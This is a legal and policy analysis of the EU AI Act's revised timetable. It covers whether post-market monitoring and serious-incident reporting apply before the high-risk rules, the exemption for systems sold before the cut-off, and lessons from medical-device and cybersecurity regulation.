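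The text of Article 113 weighs against these arguments. Recitals help to interpret an EU law but cannot override a clear article, and a court that adopted a common start would have to add two more articles to the list of exceptions. The negotiating history is inconclusive. The marked-up text on which governments commented in February 2026 contained the words "Chapter III and corresponding obligations" in the exemption for existing systems, while the adopted version refers only to Chapter III. The legislators may have deleted the extra words to narrow the postponement, or because they considered them redundant.

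The Court of Justice usually considers a provision's context and purpose as well as its wording, so a common start seems most likely, particularly for regulated products, where the literal reading contradicts the machinery provisions. The Court could reach the same dates without adding anything to Article 113 by accepting the argument that the duties have no system to apply to. The literal reading is strongest for incident reporting under Annex III, because that duty could work alone and would also have started in August 2026 under the old timetable.

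### What authorities and law firms say

The European Commission has not directly addressed the question in its online timeline, but the timeline suggests that monitoring and incident reporting are postponed too. From August 2026, it lists enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, the bans, the transparency rules and AI literacy, but not monitoring or incident reporting. It gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates for the rules on high-risk systems, without listing any duty separately.

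The European Commission's earlier statements fitted the old timetable. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), it announced that the reporting rules would apply from August 2026. The Act required final guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September, and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025) expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the final version had still not appeared in late July 2026, days before that date. The delay alone does not suspend the duty, since Article 73 does not make reporting conditional on guidance, but it does suggest that the Commission was not preparing to receive reports in August.

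The plainest official statement is *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank and financial supervisor, which gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the start dates for incident reporting. The bank groups reporting with the classification rules and the duties of providers and deployers. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, similarly describes the whole legal framework for high-risk systems as postponed. Neither authority explains how it derives this from Article 113, and neither can bind the courts or the authorities of other countries.

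Law firms mostly avoid the problem. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) correctly says that all remaining provisions the legislators had not postponed apply from August 2026, but names only transparency as the main new task. It advises companies to align their monitoring and incident procedures with the guidance due in September 2027. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists the bans, general-purpose models, transparency and AI literacy as the areas where enforcement begins. The German firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the new dates concern Sections 1 to 3 but does not discuss what this means for the rest.

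A provider that looks up the duty online may find the opposite answer. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a widely used reference site, gives 2 August 2026 as the date the article comes into force. Digital Policy Alert gives the same date for both monitoring and reporting.

Even a provider that accepted the literal reading could have trouble complying. It would have to report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred, and many governments were late in setting up theirs. The Future of Privacy Forum found in late July 2026 that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their single point of contact, the authority that represents a country on AI Act matters. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had sent provisional notifications.

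### What a provider risks by not reporting

The AI Act's own fines mostly do not cover breaches of Articles 72 and 73. Article 99(4) provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the duties it lists. The list includes the provider duties in Article 16 and the transparency rules, but not Articles 72 and 73. From December 2027, when Article 17 applies, an authority could punish a provider for lacking monitoring and reporting procedures, because Article 16 requires a quality management system.

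During the negotiations, France warned that people might read the list to mean that authorities cannot fine a company for breaking a duty missing from it. The legislators responded in Article 99(1), which now expressly allows member states to set administrative fines and covers "any infringement" of the Act. A country can therefore fine a provider that fails to report, but national law determines whether there is a fine and how large it is.

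The AI Office has broader powers. Under the new Article 75c(4), it can fine breaches of "any applicable provision" at the level of Article 99(4), including provisions that Article 99(4) does not list. On the literal reading, the companies most exposed today are therefore large AI developers that sell high-risk systems based on their own models. They would argue that Articles 72 and 73 are not yet meaningfully "applicable" to them. EU law requires a clear legal basis for penalties, so a court would probably hesitate to uphold a fine for a duty that the Commission leaves out of its timeline.

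Austria had proposed starting the high-risk duties in August 2026 as planned and postponing only the fines, so that authorities could guide companies and order corrections in the meantime. The legislators rejected this for the three sections. If the literal reading is right, though, the result for monitoring and reporting is close to Austria's proposal, because those duties are binding while the penalties are uncertain and there is no final guidance.

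### A recruitment tool sold in March 2027

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a software company, the provider, starts selling a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Its first customer, a supermarket chain, is the deployer. Annex III lists AI for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, and this program profiles individuals, so it will count as high-risk once Article 6 applies.

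| Provision | Subject | Position on 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Staff training in AI | Binds the provider and the employer |
| Article 4a | Sensitive data for detecting bias | The provider may rely on it, under strict conditions |
| Article 5 | Bans | Binds both |
| Article 6 and Annex III | High-risk classification | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 8–15 | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logs, human oversight | Start on 2 December 2027 |
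| Articles 16–21 | Provider's quality management, record-keeping and correction | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 | Employer's duties, including telling candidates about the system | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 43, 47 and 48 | Pre-market assessment, declaration of conformity, CE marking | Formally in application, but the duty in Article 16 has not started |
| Article 49 | Registration in the EU database | Formally in application, effect disputed |
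| Article 50 | Transparency | Binds if the program chats with candidates or generates content |
| Article 72 | Post-market monitoring | Formally in application, effect disputed |
| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents | Formally in application, effect disputed |
| Article 85 | Complaints to the authority | Available for breaches of rules that apply |
| Article 86 | Candidate's right to an explanation | Formally in application, effect disputed |

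The company can lawfully sell the program that day without assessing it, writing technical documentation or building in logs. It must still avoid the banned practices, such as inferring employees' emotions in the workplace. If the program includes a chatbot that interviews candidates, the candidates must be able to know that it is a machine.

Article 86 raises the same question as monitoring and reporting. It gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system from Annex III to make a decision that significantly affects them. It is in Chapter IX, so the general date applies. On the literal reading, a rejected candidate could demand an explanation from the supermarket chain in March 2027. On either of the other readings, the candidate would have to wait until the high-risk rules begin and meanwhile rely on data protection law, which separately limits automated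 decisions.

Suppose that on 10 May the supermarket's staff discover that the program consistently ranks applicants over 50 below younger ones with the same experience, and they tell the software company the same day. EU law forbids age discrimination in employment, so this could be a breach of fundamental rights and therefore a serious incident. If Article 73 already applies, the company must report it to the national authority by 25 May at the latest, then investigate and correct the fault. If the duty starts with the other high-risk rules, or has no system to apply to yet, the company need not report anything under the AI Act. The supermarket chain is answerable under equality law in either case.

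The supermarket had no duty under the AI Act to alert the company, because Article 26 does not yet apply. If its staff had kept quiet, the company might never have learned of the problem, and even on the literal reading the authority would probably not have received a report.

The authority the company reports to also depends on who developed the underlying model. If the software company built the program on its own general-purpose model, it would report to the AI Office, which could impose the higher fines for failing to report. If it bought the model from someone else, it would normally report to a national authority, and national penalty rules would apply.

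It is unclear when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply to recruitment systems, but they will apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest. The company will have been selling its program for nine months by then, so the exemption for existing systems could keep the program outside both articles unless its design changes significantly.

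## What happens to systems sold before the new date?

Most high-risk systems sold before the new dates will stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. This exemption is in Article 111(2) of the AI Act, which the European Union rewrote in the AI Omnibus. It covers systems already on the market or in use "before the date of application of Chapter III", and only significant design changes from that date onwards can end it. It applies to deployers as well as providers, so a supermarket that uses an exempt recruitment program is also exempt from the deployer's duties, such as telling candidates about the system.

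The legislators had put a similar exemption in the 2024 Act to give operators legal certainty and time to adapt, and to let people go on using existing systems, according to the European Commission's *Recital 177* page. The 2024 text had a single cut-off, 2 August 2026, although the rules for AI in regulated products were due to start a year later. Each group's new cut-off appears to be the date its rules start. For regulated products, the legislators thus postponed the duties by one year but the cut-off by two. A lift with AI-based safety controls that first goes on sale in 2027 can now be exempt, which the old text ruled out.

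The Act's bans apply to every system, whatever its sale date. On a literal reading, the article exempts older high-risk systems from the rest of the Act, so a recruitment chatbot sold before the cut-off would not have to tell candidates that it is a machine, while a chatbot selling shoes, which is not high-risk, would have to tell customers. The legislators probably did not intend this. In Recital 39 of the AI Omnibus, they write that after a significant change an operator must comply with the provisions "applicable to high-risk AI systems", which suggests that the exemption covers only those provisions.

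### One sale can protect a whole product line

Under Recital 39, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit before the cut-off may keep selling units of the same "type and model" without any additional obligations or certification. A manufacturer that sells one AI-controlled lift in July 2028 could therefore install identical lifts in 2035 without assessing their AI under the Act.

This rule suits lifts better than software, because a lift has a model number and leaves the factory in a fixed form. A company that runs its program on its own servers can change it for all customers overnight, and the legislators do not explain what counts as the same type and model for such a program. They also write that the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", but two sentences later they say that a significant change ends it. Under Article 111(2) itself, only a significant change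 ends the exemption, so a small one should leave it intact.

The exemption applies to the system, not to the general-purpose model inside it. The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) notes that a business may become the provider of a high-risk system by configuring or fine-tuning such a model for a use listed in Annex III. A recruitment program that first goes on sale in 2028 would therefore have to comply even if it ran on a model from 2025.

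### Which date is the cut-off?

The sections of Chapter III start to apply on different dates between August 2025 and August 2028, so "the date of application of Chapter III", read literally, could mean any of those dates.

The later dates make the most sense, because the legislators say in Recital 39 that they wanted to protect systems sold before "the relevant provisions" apply. SRD Rechtsanwälte reads the cut-off as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same date for Annex III. The EU's data protection authorities understood the Commission's proposal for Annex III systems the same way, according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed "Digital Omnibus on AI" Regulation* (2026).

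The European Commission has been slow to update its guidance. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, mention the postponement in one paragraph but repeat the old cut-off in the next. Its answers to frequently asked questions still gave the old cut-off in August 2026. A company relying on either document would wrongly conclude that a program first sold in March 2027 cannot be exempt.

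### Systems for public authorities

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system has not changed. The Commission's answers and Soares both give 31 December 2030 for these systems, but that date applies to the AI components of large EU databases such as the Schengen Information System.

Whether a system is intended for public authorities depends largely on how its provider presents it. The Act defines intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A company that advertises its recruitment program to town councils would have to make it compliant by 2030, while a competitor that sells only to supermarkets would not. A company that sells the same program to both kinds of customer would have to maintain two versions or make the whole product compliant.

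### The advantage of selling early

Critics argue that the postponement and the exemption together reward companies for selling high-risk systems before the rules start. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Soares, writing for Tech Policy Press, that a hiring system sold before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless someone substantially alters it. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, said that a large share of high-risk systems sold by then would never have to comply. He thinks some companies might rush risky systems onto the market to avoid the cost of complying. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, expects the incentive to be strongest for the riskiest systems because the most duties apply to them.

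A company gains an advantage by selling its system before the new date. If two companies develop equivalent recruitment programs, and one sells its first copy on 1 December 2027 and the other on 2 December, only the second must document, assess, register and monitor its program. Under Recital 39, the first can keep selling its program to new customers for years at a lower cost.

The 2024 Act already contained this incentive, with a cut-off in August 2026. The postponement gave companies another 16 months to use it, or two years for regulated products, so more systems can be exempt. Companies also now know exactly how long they have, because fixed dates replaced the Commission's trigger. But a system stays exempt only while its design is essentially the same, so most of the critics' argument depends on what counts as a significant change.

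### What counts as a significant change?

Under Recital 177, a "significant change" is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", an unforeseen change to an assessed system's compliance or purpose that requires a new pre-market assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

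This definition is hard to apply to an exempt system because it starts from an assessment that such a system has usually never gone through. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) finds the same gap in general-purpose systems that nobody has assessed for a particular use. An authority could take the strict view that every change affecting compliance counts, since no assessment foresaw any change. Or it could compare the updated system with the version on sale at the cut-off and check whether the risks have grown.

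The second approach is closer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's manual on EU product rules. According to Schnurr, the Blue Guide treats a modified product as new if its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. The choice of approach matters most when a change improves the system. Retraining a program to remove a bias makes it safer, but on the strict view it also affects compliance, so the provider may lose the exemption.

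Changes to systems that keep learning after sale do not count if the provider planned and documented them and the initial assessment covered them. A provider with no initial assessment can hardly use this rule. Planning the changes in advance would also be difficult. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) know of no technique that limits in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

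The European Commission has to write guidelines on substantial modification, according to its *Article 96* page, and Schnurr reported in June 2026 that the AI Office was still developing them. The draft guidelines on classification restate the exemption without explaining what ends it. Schnurr recommends lists of changes that do and do not count, modelled on EU guidance for medical devices. That guidance uses examples and a decision flowchart to address the similar problem of which software changes end the transitional treatment of older devices. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported CERRE's series and would benefit from predictable rules, but regulators need clear rules as much as companies do.

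### Three updates to the recruitment tool

The software company from the earlier example started selling its recruitment program in March 2027, so the program is exempt when the Annex III rules start on 2 December. Suppose the company releases three updates in 2028.

In January, it fixes a bug that made the program crash on very long applications. This is ordinary maintenance. The program ranks candidates as before and serves the same purpose, so the exemption should still apply. The fix would be harder to treat as ordinary maintenance if the bug had made the program ignore the last page of every application, because correcting it would change the rankings.

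In April, the company retrains the program on the past twelve months of applications. Schnurr uses almost the same case to show where the law is unclear. The type of data and the purpose stay the same, but performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. If the program becomes less accurate for older applicants, the change affects a high-risk requirement and probably ends the exemption. If tests show no meaningful difference, the company has a good argument that nothing significant has changed. It would need test results from before and after the update for that, although the Act did not require it to keep any.

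In September, the company replaces the program's general-purpose model with a newer one. Schnurr leaves this case open as well, since a provider might have planned for such a replacement in its initial assessment. The recruitment company has no such assessment. Replacing the model is likely to change how the program reads and compares applications, and it resembles the change of software architecture in Recital 128, so the exemption would probably end.

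The company would then need to comply in full before releasing the update. Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer that modifies an assessed product does not have to repeat tests on parts the change does not affect. The recruitment company has no earlier tests to reuse, so it would have to document and assess the whole program. The supermarket would take on the deployer's duties when it started using the new version.

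Customers can end the exemption too. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a program for ranking external applicants and then uses it to decide on promotions, adding attendance records and analysis of video recordings. He considers this likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. If the retailer only adjusted the scoring weights through the seller's settings, it would be less clear whether this was a substantial modification.

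### How long can a design stay the same?

Schnurr describes short update cycles as common in the AI industry, so many exempt systems may not escape the rules permanently. If retraining counts as a significant change, a system that its provider retrains every year would lose the exemption by the end of 2028. Systems that change rarely could keep it much longer. Lift control software may run for decades, and a bank may keep the same credit-scoring formula for years.

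Providers can also keep a design unchanged. The recruitment company could offer the new model as a separate, fully compliant product and continue to sell the 2027 version to customers who want a cheaper one. The old version would not benefit from better models, and in a fast-moving market customters might soon abandon it. More troublingly, the company might postpone useful improvements. Suppose it learned in May 2028 that the program ranked applicants over 50 too low. Retraining might correct the fault but bring the program under the high-risk rules, so the company would have a reason to look for a smaller repair that preserved the exemption.

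### Which other laws still apply?

An exempt system remains subject to other EU law. The AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, almost entirely unaffected. A rejected candidate can therefore still ask how an automated decision was made and, if no person was meaningfully involved, usually demand that someone review it. The duty to respond falls mainly on the supermarket, which decides how to use the data. The GDPR does not require the software company to test its program before selling it.

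Equality law forbids the supermarket to discriminate, whatever software it uses. A candidate who presents facts that suggest discrimination can require the employer to prove that there was none. Those facts are hard to find, because a candidate sees only their own rejection. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, equality bodies can ask market surveillance authorities for documents that companies keep under the Act. For an exempt program, those documents may not exist. Equality bodies can still use any powers they have under other laws to question the employer directly.

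The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective AI-controlled lift can claim compensation under it even if the lift is exempt from the AI Act. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it is of little use to a candidate who has lost the chance of a job.

These laws mostly give people a remedy after something has gone wrong. They do little to replace the tests, logs and human oversight that the high-risk rules would require beforehand.

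Customers might demand compliance anyway. Public authorities have the strongest reason, since they must comply by August 2030 themselves. A private employer that fears discrimination claims may also want to see test results, and may prefer products with the CE marking once some competing products have it. But an exempt program could be more attractive because it spares the employer its own duties under the AI Act. There is no published evidence yet of which consideration matters more to buyers.

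### Are companies launching earlier?

There is also no published evidence that companies are bringing launches forward to qualify. The people Soares interviewed in spring 2026 warned that companies might do this but named none that had. The cut-off for Annex III systems is still a year away, and a company needs only one lawful sale before then, so a rush might not become visible until late 2027.

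It would be hard to prove that a company launching in November 2027 had moved the date forward to beat the cut-off, because AI companies already have commercial reasons to release products quickly. A sharp rise in launches of hiring, credit and education software just before the cut-off, followed by a drop, would be better evidence of rushing, especially if general-purpose software showed no similar pattern. If the exemption also frees providers from registration, as its wording suggests, the EU database will not supply those figures and authorities will have no list of the exempt systems.

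## Can monitoring come before pre-market assessment?

Whether or not the AI Act already requires it, legislators in the EU or elsewhere could choose to have monitoring start before pre-market assessment, if that order works. Since the 1980s, economists have studied a closely related choice: whether the state should control a risk before it causes harm or hold companies liable afterwards.

### Rules before harm and liability after it

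In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared safety rules, which bind a company in advance, with liability, which makes it pay compensation later. He argued that safety rules have the advantage when companies could not pay for all the harm they might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue. He argued that liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than the authorities do, and that it tends to cost less to run because courts examine only cases in which harm occurred.

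A passenger injured by an AI-controlled lift knows about the injury and can sue, so liability gives the manufacturer a reason to take care. A job applicant rarely learns that a program ranked them unfairly, and a small software company could not compensate thousands of applicants. Both facts favour checking a recruitment program before sale. But its provider understands it far better than any authority does, and checking every program costs more than investigating the few that attract complaints. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on one.

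Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason to combine liability with regulation. It matters for AI because it concerns uncertainty about what the law requires. Their 1987 working paper sets out the model. Let x be a company's level of precaution, C(x) the cost of that precaution and A(x) the expected cost of accidents, which falls as x rises. The best level for society, x*, minimises C(x) + A(x). At x*, one more unit of precaution costs as much as the expected accident losses it prevents.

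Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if a court decides that it took too little care, and it cannot be sure where the court will draw the line. It therefore minimises C(x) + A(x)R(x), where R(x) is the probability that the line turns out to be above its own level of care. At x*, one more unit of precaution changes the company's expected costs by

C′(x*)[1 − R(x*)] − A(x*)q(x*)

where q(x*) measures how strongly the company expects the line to lie close to x*. If the result is positive, the company saves money by taking less care than society needs. If it is negative, the company takes too much.

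Suppose another unit of precaution costs 1, expected accident costs are 10, and the company thinks the court is as likely to be stricter than x* as more lenient, so R is 0.5. If the court's standard could fall anywhere in a range 50 units wide, q is 1/50 and the result is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the company takes too little care. If the range is 5 units wide, q is 1/5 and the result is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The company then takes too much care, because a little extra precaution greatly reduces its chance of having to pay.

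Kolstad and colleagues used genetic engineering as an example of a technology whose legal standard is very uncertain. AI without harmonised standards resembles it. In such cases, a minimum safety rule raises the company's level of care, since the company then knows that no court will accept less. They also found that if liability applies too, the minimum should be lower than x*, the socially optimal level of care, because the incentives from regulation and liability add up. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, completed the proof with a mild extra assumption.

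For AI, this favours modest requirements before sale and strong control afterwards over postponing everything. However, the model assumes that the company knows exactly what the minimum is and that an authority is certain to enforce it. The AI Act's broad requirements, such as "sufficiently representative" data, do not fit that assumption while standards are missing. A duty to keep logs or report a death fits it much better.

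Monitoring and reporting supply information that regulators can use to write better rules and victims' representatives can use to bring cases. They are neither safety rules nor liability in the economists' sense, because they begin after sale but compensate nobody. Under Article 73, for example, an authority that receives a report of a fundamental-rights breach must inform the public bodies that protect those rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

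### Monitoring without a baseline

A provider that has never assessed its system may not know what to monitor for. Article 72 refers it to the postponed requirements, but engineers have not agreed on how to measure several of them. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026), a proposal for how regulators can learn from the AI Act, notes that there is no consensus on the thresholds for bias, robustness, accuracy or explainability. In its five-stage cycle, a provider translates the legal requirements into tests and runs them before reporting.

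A provider does not need a threshold to recognise harm when someone dies or when a lift stops between floors and injures a passenger. The Act's definition of post-market monitoring is also looser than Article 72. It covers reviewing experience from a system's use to identify any need for corrective or preventive action, which a provider can do without a list of requirements.

A provider could also use the system's first months on the market as the baseline. That would reveal a decline in performance, but not a fault that existed from the start. If the recruitment program has always ranked applicants over 50 too low, its monthly figures will look stable. Only a comparison between age groups would expose the problem, and someone would have to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

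The objection is therefore much stronger against systematic monitoring than against reporting visible harm. Breaches of fundamental rights fall between these cases, and the European Commission's draft guidance interprets them broadly. According to Latham & Watkins, the draft treats an indirect causal link as enough to require a report, so a provider would have to report a loan refusal based on a flawed AI assessment. The provider could use equality law to decide whether the refusal was discriminatory, but it would need its own measure of accuracy to decide whether the assessment was flawed.

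### Data that only customers have

Monitoring also works less well if the law does not yet require deployers to keep logs or pass on what they see. The company that sells the recruitment program may know only the scores, not whom the supermarket interviewed and hired. Under Article 73, the provider's 15-day limit for reporting an incident can run from the day the deployer becomes aware of it. If the deployer waits three weeks to tell the provider, the provider could miss the deadline before it learns of the incident.

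Providers have some ways round the problem. Many run their software on their own servers and already hold the logs. Article 72 of the EU AI Act allows them to use data from "other sources" as well as from deployers, and they can require customers in the sales contract to report faults. But the providers most likely to include such a clause are probably those that would take monitoring seriously anyway.

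Legislators could start the deployer's duty to report incidents at the same time as the provider's. According to Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance gives deployers 24 hours to report. That deadline is short, but reporting is not expensive.

### Systems that appear on no list

If nobody has registered high-risk systems, an authority does not know which companies should be sending it reports. If it receives no reports about recruitment software, it cannot tell whether the software is safe or whether no provider thinks the reporting duty applies to them.

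An authority without a register can still act on the reports it receives, because providers have to identify themselves and their products. A register mainly helps to find the companies that don't report. An authority could partly make up for the lack of one by asking large employers and banks which systems they use and comparing the answers with its reports.

For most Annex III systems, a register would require only a name, a description and contact details, which a company can supply without testing anything. Late standards and missing notified bodies are therefore no reason to delay registration. Uncertainty about which systems are high-risk is an obstacle, however, because a company has to classify its product before registering it.

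### Harm that reports come too late to prevent

The most serious objection to monitoring first is that someone has to be harmed before there is anything to report, whereas a pre-market assessment might have found the fault before the program left the laboratory. The weight of this objection depends on what each kind of check catches in practice, and the most detailed evidence comes from medical devices in the United States.

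Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show only that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, as *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains. Some manufacturers test their devices on patient data before clearance and others do not, so researchers can compare the two groups.

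*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3 per cent) accounted for 182 recall events, 109 of which concerned diagnostic or measurement errors.

After adjustment for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This supports assessing products before sale. But 79 of the recall events, or 43 per cent, came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Monitoring therefore seems likely to find the most problems in the first year of use. A system that went on sale in August 2026 would complete its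 first year before the main high-risk rules begin.

Lee and colleagues compared existing records, so they cannot show that validation would have prevented the recalls. They also excluded software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls. Publicly traded manufacturers had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, so company characteristics may matter at least as much as testing.

A later study found weaker evidence for the importance of testing. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from authorisation until recall or August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information on clinical studies had an estimated hazard of recall 1.39 times that of other devices. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are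 compatible with no difference.

Estimates were larger for signals from devices in use. The hazard was 4.28 times as high for devices flagged by a tool that collects post-market safety reports (interval 1.01 to 13.10). This is partly expected, since the same fault can prompt both a report and a recall. Ren and colleagues also estimated a higher hazard for devices that people had used incorrectly, although the interval narrowly includes no effect. A manufacturer's laboratory tests may well miss such mistakes.

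Pre-market studies can also miss whole groups of patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that manufacturers had published clinical performance studies for only half of the devices at approval. Only a quarter of the studies addressed age-related subgroups, so most could not have shown whether a device worked worse for older people. A manufacturer that monitored performance by age could discover this later, but only after the device had worked poorly for some patients.

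Recruitment and credit software has no comparable public record of recalls. Its faults are also harder to notice than a wrong measurement, so fewer would be found without deliberate checks. The medical evidence supports using both assessment and monitoring, and gives little reason to think that either can replace the other.

### What early reports would cost and yield

Reporting is cheaper than assessment for most companies because its cost depends on how often something goes wrong. A provider with no serious incidents needs someone to receive complaints and recognise a reportable one, while a provider preparing for assessment has to test and document its system whether or not it causes harm. The difference can be large in medicine, where *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a review of published research, describes clinical validation as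 slow and financially burdensome. Reporting also has costs, because the Commission's draft template is extensive and a provider may have to complete it within days.

In return, regulators would learn which faults occur in practice, and standards writers could concentrate on them. Reports from 2027 would come too late for some of the first standards but could improve later versions. Buscemi and colleagues caution that such learning is not automatic, citing a review of ten years of regulatory sandboxes in finance that found little evidence that what participating firms gained also improved the wider regulatory system. Regulators have to decide in advance what they want to learn, keep negative results, collect evidence in a comparable form, and have a way to change guidance or rules in response.

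The common template would make incident reports easier to compare, and the European Commission says it also wants its approach to align with the OECD's framework for reporting AI incidents. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission of every serious incident, so one institution could see patterns across countries.

### Older medical devices under newer surveillance rules

The EU has already separated monitoring from certification for medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation began to apply on 26 May 2021, replacing directives from the 1990s. Manufacturers with certificates under the old directives could keep selling their devices for a transitional period, as long as they did not significantly change the design or purpose. But Article 120 applied the new rules on post-market surveillance, incident reporting and registration to these devices from the first day.

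The transition for certificates was due to end in May 2024, but legislators extended it in 2023 because notified bodies could not process the applications in time. Manufacturers of the highest-risk devices now have until 31 December 2027, and most others until 31 December 2028. The dates for the surveillance and reporting duties did not change. The AI Act later adopted the same pattern of 15-, ten- and two-day reporting limits.

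To get the extra time, a manufacturer had to introduce a quality management system that met the new rules and apply for certification by May 2024, then sign an agreement with a notified body by September 2024. A provider of an exempt AI system has no such intermediate steps, and it has no final deadline either unless the system is intended for use by public authorities.

This precedent is weaker support for monitoring first than it seems. Most of the older devices had already passed an outside assessment under the directives, so their manufacturers had test results, a technical file and a list of known risks to compare with how the devices performed in use. The closest match to AI is software in the old lowest-risk class, which manufacturers could certify themselves. The new regulation moved much of this software into classes that need a notified body, but it can stay on sale with no outside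 assessment until the end of 2028, more than seven years after its manufacturer became subject to the new surveillance rules. Even for this software, the manufacturer had to declare before May 2021 that the product met the old requirements, whereas many providers of recruitment software have never made an equivalent declaration.

National authorities were also used to receiving reports under the earlier directives, which helped because Eudamed, the central EU database for these devices, was not ready in 2021. The medical device rules show that surveillance can begin years before new certification, but not how much safer early surveillance made the devices, because the EU changed the rules on surveillance, classification and certification together.

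### Cybersecurity reporting since September 2026

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of hardware and software, comes closer to reversing the usual order. According to Faegre Drinker's *September 2026 EU Compliance Deadlines for Connected Product Manufacturers* (2026), manufacturers have had to report since 11 September 2026. Most of the other obligations, including the security requirements that products must meet before sale, start 15 months later, on 11 December 2027. That gap is about as long as the postponement for Annex III systems.

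A manufacturer must report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident affecting a product's security. It sends a first alert within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, and within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. One online platform passes the reports to national computer security teams. The manufacturer must also warn affected users.

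The duty covers products already on the market, including those whose security support has ended. It applies only to exploitation that the manufacturer identifies on or after 11 September, so companies did not have to search their archives.

Manufacturers can manage this without an earlier assessment because they can recognise an attack whether or not the product meets any standard. Security researchers and customers also help by looking for security flaws, whereas nobody looks systematically for bias in hiring software. The legislators apparently also distinguished reporting from broader monitoring, since the duties to identify and document vulnerabilities and provide free security updates throughout a product's support period do not start until December 2027.

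The Cyber Resilience Act has an exemption for older products similar to the AI Act's. Under Article 69, products sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the main requirements unless someone substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty still applies to them. The AI Act's exemption has no exception for reporting. The manufacturer of an internet-connected lift must therefore report an attack in which hackers exploit a flaw in it, however old the model is, but may never have to report under the AI Act if the lift's AI injures a passenger.

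Enforcement is less complete. Faegre Drinker describes fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of the reporting article, although micro and small enterprises do not face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. But Article 71, which sets the starting dates, brings forward the reporting article but not the article on fines. Read literally, it does not allow fines under the Act before December 2027. The reporting duty is less than three months old, so it is too early to tell whether companies comply without fines.

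### What has to start together

The objections and the two precedents suggest that monitoring needs five things from its first day: definitions, logs, duties for deployers, an authority to receive reports, and a penalty for failing to report.

| Element | Older medical devices, from May 2021 | Cyber Resilience Act, from September 2026 | AI Act, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | In place | In place for the events to report | "Serious incident" in place, "high-risk" from December 2027 or August 2028 |
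| Logs or records | Technical file from the earlier assessment | No early duty | Postponed |
| Duties of users or deployers | Doctors and patients can report to authorities | None | Postponed |
| Recipient | Existing national authorities | National security teams, through one platform | National authorities, many of them late, and the AI Office |
| Sanction | National penalties | Fines, apparently from December 2027 | Uncertain, except for systems the AI Office supervises |

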